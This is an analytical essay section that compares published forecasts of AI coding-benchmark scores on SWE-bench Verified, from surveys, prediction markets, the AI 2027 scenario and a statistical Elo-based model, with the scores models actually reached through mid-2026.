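The 3% and the 50% appear to come from different SWE-bench sets. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% on the full set, while the 49% that Anthropic reported for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on Verified. Elsewhere in the interview, however, Amodei says the rise from 3% to 50% was on internal benchmarks that measure the same thing. If so, the comparison may have been fair, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

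The change of test set does not by itself explain why Amodei's forecast missed. If Claude 3 Opus would have scored twice as high on Verified, or about 7.6%, a logistic curve from there to 50% in ten months still reaches about 95% a year later, so his forecast of 90% was slightly below the trend he was using. That trend was too steep because it ran from a model without tools to one with them, as did the line from Claude 2 to Devin. The odds of resolving an issue on Verified grew by a factor of 4.4 from October 2024 to November 2025, whereas the adjusted trend had them growing by a factor of about 12 in ten months.

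Amodei also suspected that a score of 90% or 95% would show that models could do a significant fraction of software engineering tasks on their own, as long as developers had not trained too closely for the benchmark. Models later reached such scores, but evidence of contamination also emerged, which makes his condition hard to check.

Many traders shared his timing. In February 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an autonomous agent resolving 90% of SWE-bench tasks at 63% by 2026 and 72% by 2027. These odds imply that if any agent succeeded by the later deadline, there was a nearly 90% chance that one would succeed by the earlier deadline. By July, the odds had fallen to 50% for 2026 but only to 69% for 2027. The 2026 odds fell to 8% in December. The first score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified came three months after the earlier deadline and almost nine months before the later one.

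## Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and 2026

From late 2024, most forecasters predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores were already between 50% and 72%. They no longer had to guess how much a model would gain from its first scaffold, and their errors shrank to about 5 to 15 percentage points. Most still expected the score to rise faster than it did.

### The AI Digest survey

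AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, whom the organizers recruited mostly through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later and found that 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction. Such a group would probably lean toward predicting fast progress.

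The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Of the 146 valid ranges for this question, 87% contained it.

Some respondents argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are especially good at this kind of coding task. Others noted that labs tune their models for the benchmark and that Anthropic often puts it first in its announcements. A third group started from o3's score of 72% and argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve.

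Epoch AI thinks these arguments are broadly right and finds the miss slightly puzzling. It doubts that flawed questions held scores down to 80%, since by its own estimate there are too few of them. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% three months after the deadline, which supports this doubt. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of tasks had been solved by at least one model, so the median forecast required a single system to do slightly better than all of those models combined. Epoch AI suggests that the models may simply have fallen short on some problems, or that the miss was due to chance. It does not think forecasters as a whole should change their views much.

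The S-curve argument seems weaker than Epoch AI acknowledges. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%. Its slope falls to about 80% of the maximum at 72% and about 40% at 88%, so these forecasters were relying on a steep section that scores had mostly passed.

The starting figure also changed during the survey. The organizers first listed the best score as 55%, from an Amazon agent. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored 71.7%, and the organizers updated the reference numbers several weeks after the survey launched. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 forecasters answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered after. Epoch AI read the written explanations and found that some forecasters who gave lower numbers had reasoned from 55%. This anchoring would have lowered the median forecast, which was still too high.

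However, o3's score of 71.7% was too high a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the question allowed only one. The best score that counted at the end of 2024 was about 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. The same growth from 62% leads to about 83%, only 2 points above the outcome. The high starting point can explain the error only for respondents who started from o3's score.

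Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, was not one of them. Cotra answered on December 13, a week before the o3 announcement, and reviewed the answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which o3 soon raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who placed tenth, did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, also by expecting too much, so evidently careless forecasters were not the only ones who overestimated this benchmark.

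### The 85% forecast in AI 2027

On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year at the time, although their median dates were somewhat later. In a footnote, they forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in a comment on the LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. By then, the best score from a laboratory was about 75%.

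How bad the miss was depends on which starting score is used. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, uses 72% as the start and Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the outcome. That is a gain of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 the scenario predicted. The 72% is probably o3's score, which Lifland and his co-author Romeo Dean had declined to count in the survey. The best score at publication was around 65%, according to wingspan, and from there the gain was about half of what the scenario predicted.

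Extrapolating a simple trend would have supported the forecast. Aaron Staley, a commenter on wingspan's post, listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. The scores rose almost linearly, at 3.5 points a month, and continuing that trend gives 83% by the end of August. Staley correctly doubted that the trend would hold, because the newest models barely beat the ones before them.

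A more generous grading, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that the forecast was late by weeks rather than months. It relied on a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. To get that score, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times and used a second model to choose among the attempts. A commenter objected that nobody knew how many attempts this took or whether they cost more than a human engineer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 70.3% with parallel attempts before the scenario came out. Scores with parallel attempts therefore rose 12 points in six months, whereas the forecast needed a rise of 15 points in five.

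The objection is good, because a benchmark can allow several attempts only if the starting score allows them too. On single attempts, the first score above 85% appears to be Mythos Preview's in April 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The forecasters used this miss and their other 2025 predictions to estimate the pace of real progress relative to their scenario. For each quantitative prediction, they calculated a multiplier, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. They then averaged by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated, and got about 0.65. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 0.75, so the choice of method matters quite a lot.

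"Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow", while OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, had slightly exceeded the $18 billion forecast in "AI 2027". The original forecast placed the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the original pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The review's estimate after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

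The forecasts changed direction within two months. On April 2, 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of their scenario. The SWE-bench scores of mid-2025 correctly showed slow progress that summer but were a poor guide to the following year.

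### Forecasting from chatbot ratings

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast SWE-bench Verified scores with a statistical model instead of judgment. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. A model's Elo rating, like a chess player's, rises when it wins and falls when it loses.

The method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten:

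rating = a × release date + b.

The second fits an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, using all the models with scores and not only the frontier ones:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d))).

To forecast a score, the researchers read the expected rating for a future date off the line and put it into the curve. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in time, the same shape that overshot badly when drawn through Claude 2 and Devin, but the researchers had a better way to estimate its slope. Frontier models have ratings even if nobody has run them on SWE-bench, so the trend over time no longer depends on a handful of benchmark scores.

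Pimpale and colleagues first tested the method on past results, using 38 models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the frontier scores in each group after the first by fitting the method to all the earlier groups. The typical error (the root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when predicting scores directly from the release date.

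Replacing the Elo rating with a measure of general ability drawn from many benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points. The researchers kept Elo because almost every frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the necessary benchmark scores. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the back-test gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 for models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. It forecast 87% for the best publicly reported systems.

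The second forecast was 6 points higher than the best score at the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. That difference is within the typical error of the back-test.

Testing the simple-scaffold forecast requires a result from a similar setup. Epoch AI's runs on 95 Verified issues look comparable, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of the issues in both setups. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months before the forecast date, scored 66% in those runs. The margin of error is almost 10 points either way, but even the low end is above the forecast 54%.

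The forecast for the simple scaffold was therefore too low, and the forecast for the elaborate one was too high. The predicted gap between them was 33 points, but the real gap was probably about 15, in line with the shrinking gains from scaffolds. The researchers had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative, and this seems to have happened with the simple scaffold.

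They also gave a median date of around March 2026 for the best systems to reach 90%, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview passed 90% on April 7, 2026, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not plan to release the model generally. The first generally available model to pass 90% appears to be Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% when it was released on June 9. Either date is close to the median for a forecast made over a year ahead.

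The forecast was less accurate about the path of the scores than about the date. The fitted curve rises gradually from 87% in January to 90% in March, while the actual score stayed near 81% until February and then jumped 13 points with one model.

### Small groups and dates

Several much smaller groups made similar forecasts on Metaculus. Nine forecasters answered *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), and in February 2025 their median date was July 29, 2025. Fifteen answered *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), and in September 2025 they expected models to reach that score on January 7, 2026. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety forecast the best score at the end of 2025. Their median was 94.2%, and they gave a 25% chance that the score would be below 90.5%.

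The table compares when each forecast expected a score with when a system first reached it.

| Score | Forecast | Expected by | First reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Metaculus, 9 forecasters | July 29, 2025 | By July 1 (public leaderboard) or September (laboratories) | From 1 month early to 2 months late |
| 85% | AI 2027 | End of August 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 7 months |
| 88% | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 3 months |
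| 90% | Metaculus, 15 forecasters | January 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 3 months |
| 90% | Pimpale and colleagues | Around March 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 1 month |
| 94.2% | Harvard student group | End of 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 5 months |

Four of the six forecasts are judged by results on the same day. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in December, three of them would have looked good or even slightly cautious. The table is therefore closer to two or three independent tests of forecasting than to six.

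The student group made the least accurate forecast of the end-of-2025 score, with an estimate 13 points too high and a narrow range. It made the forecast in February 2025, when the best single-attempt score was about 65%, so it expected systems to solve more than four fifths of the still-unsolved tasks in under eleven months.

Forecasts made late in the year were more accurate. By October 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, which copied the survey question, gave a 59% chance to a score from 75% to 85% and a 31% chance to a score from 85% to 90%. The last estimate on Metaculus' version of the question was 81.8%.

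After a slow autumn, some traders became too cautious. In December 2025, those on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave 2026 a 41% chance and 2025 a 4% chance, so they thought AI would probably not reach 95% until 2027 or later. By May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview, the chance for 2026 had risen to 82%, although only eight people had traded.

Under the market's rules, which allow a paper, a leaderboard entry or another credible source as proof, the answer is 2026. The scores Anthropic reported in June reached the threshold, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, lists an independent result of 95.00% for Fable 5 from Vals AI. Claude Opus 5 scored higher in July, which removed any doubt about rounding.

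### Where the same forecasters were too low

Overestimates like these were unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but their forecasts were far too low on two other questions in the same survey.

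Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The survey's median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to withhold high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

The starting figure for Cybench was also wrong, but this time it was too low. The organizers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45% and increasing the odds by the same factor as the respondents did gives about 71%, which removes roughly half of the error. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench was also too low, at 66% for the best systems. They forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the level of a strong human solution, and the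 outcome was 1.13.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Cotra forecast about $17 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

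The respondents' 80% ranges followed the same order, containing the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Part of the difference arises because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be too low by at most 12 points, while revenue has no such limit.
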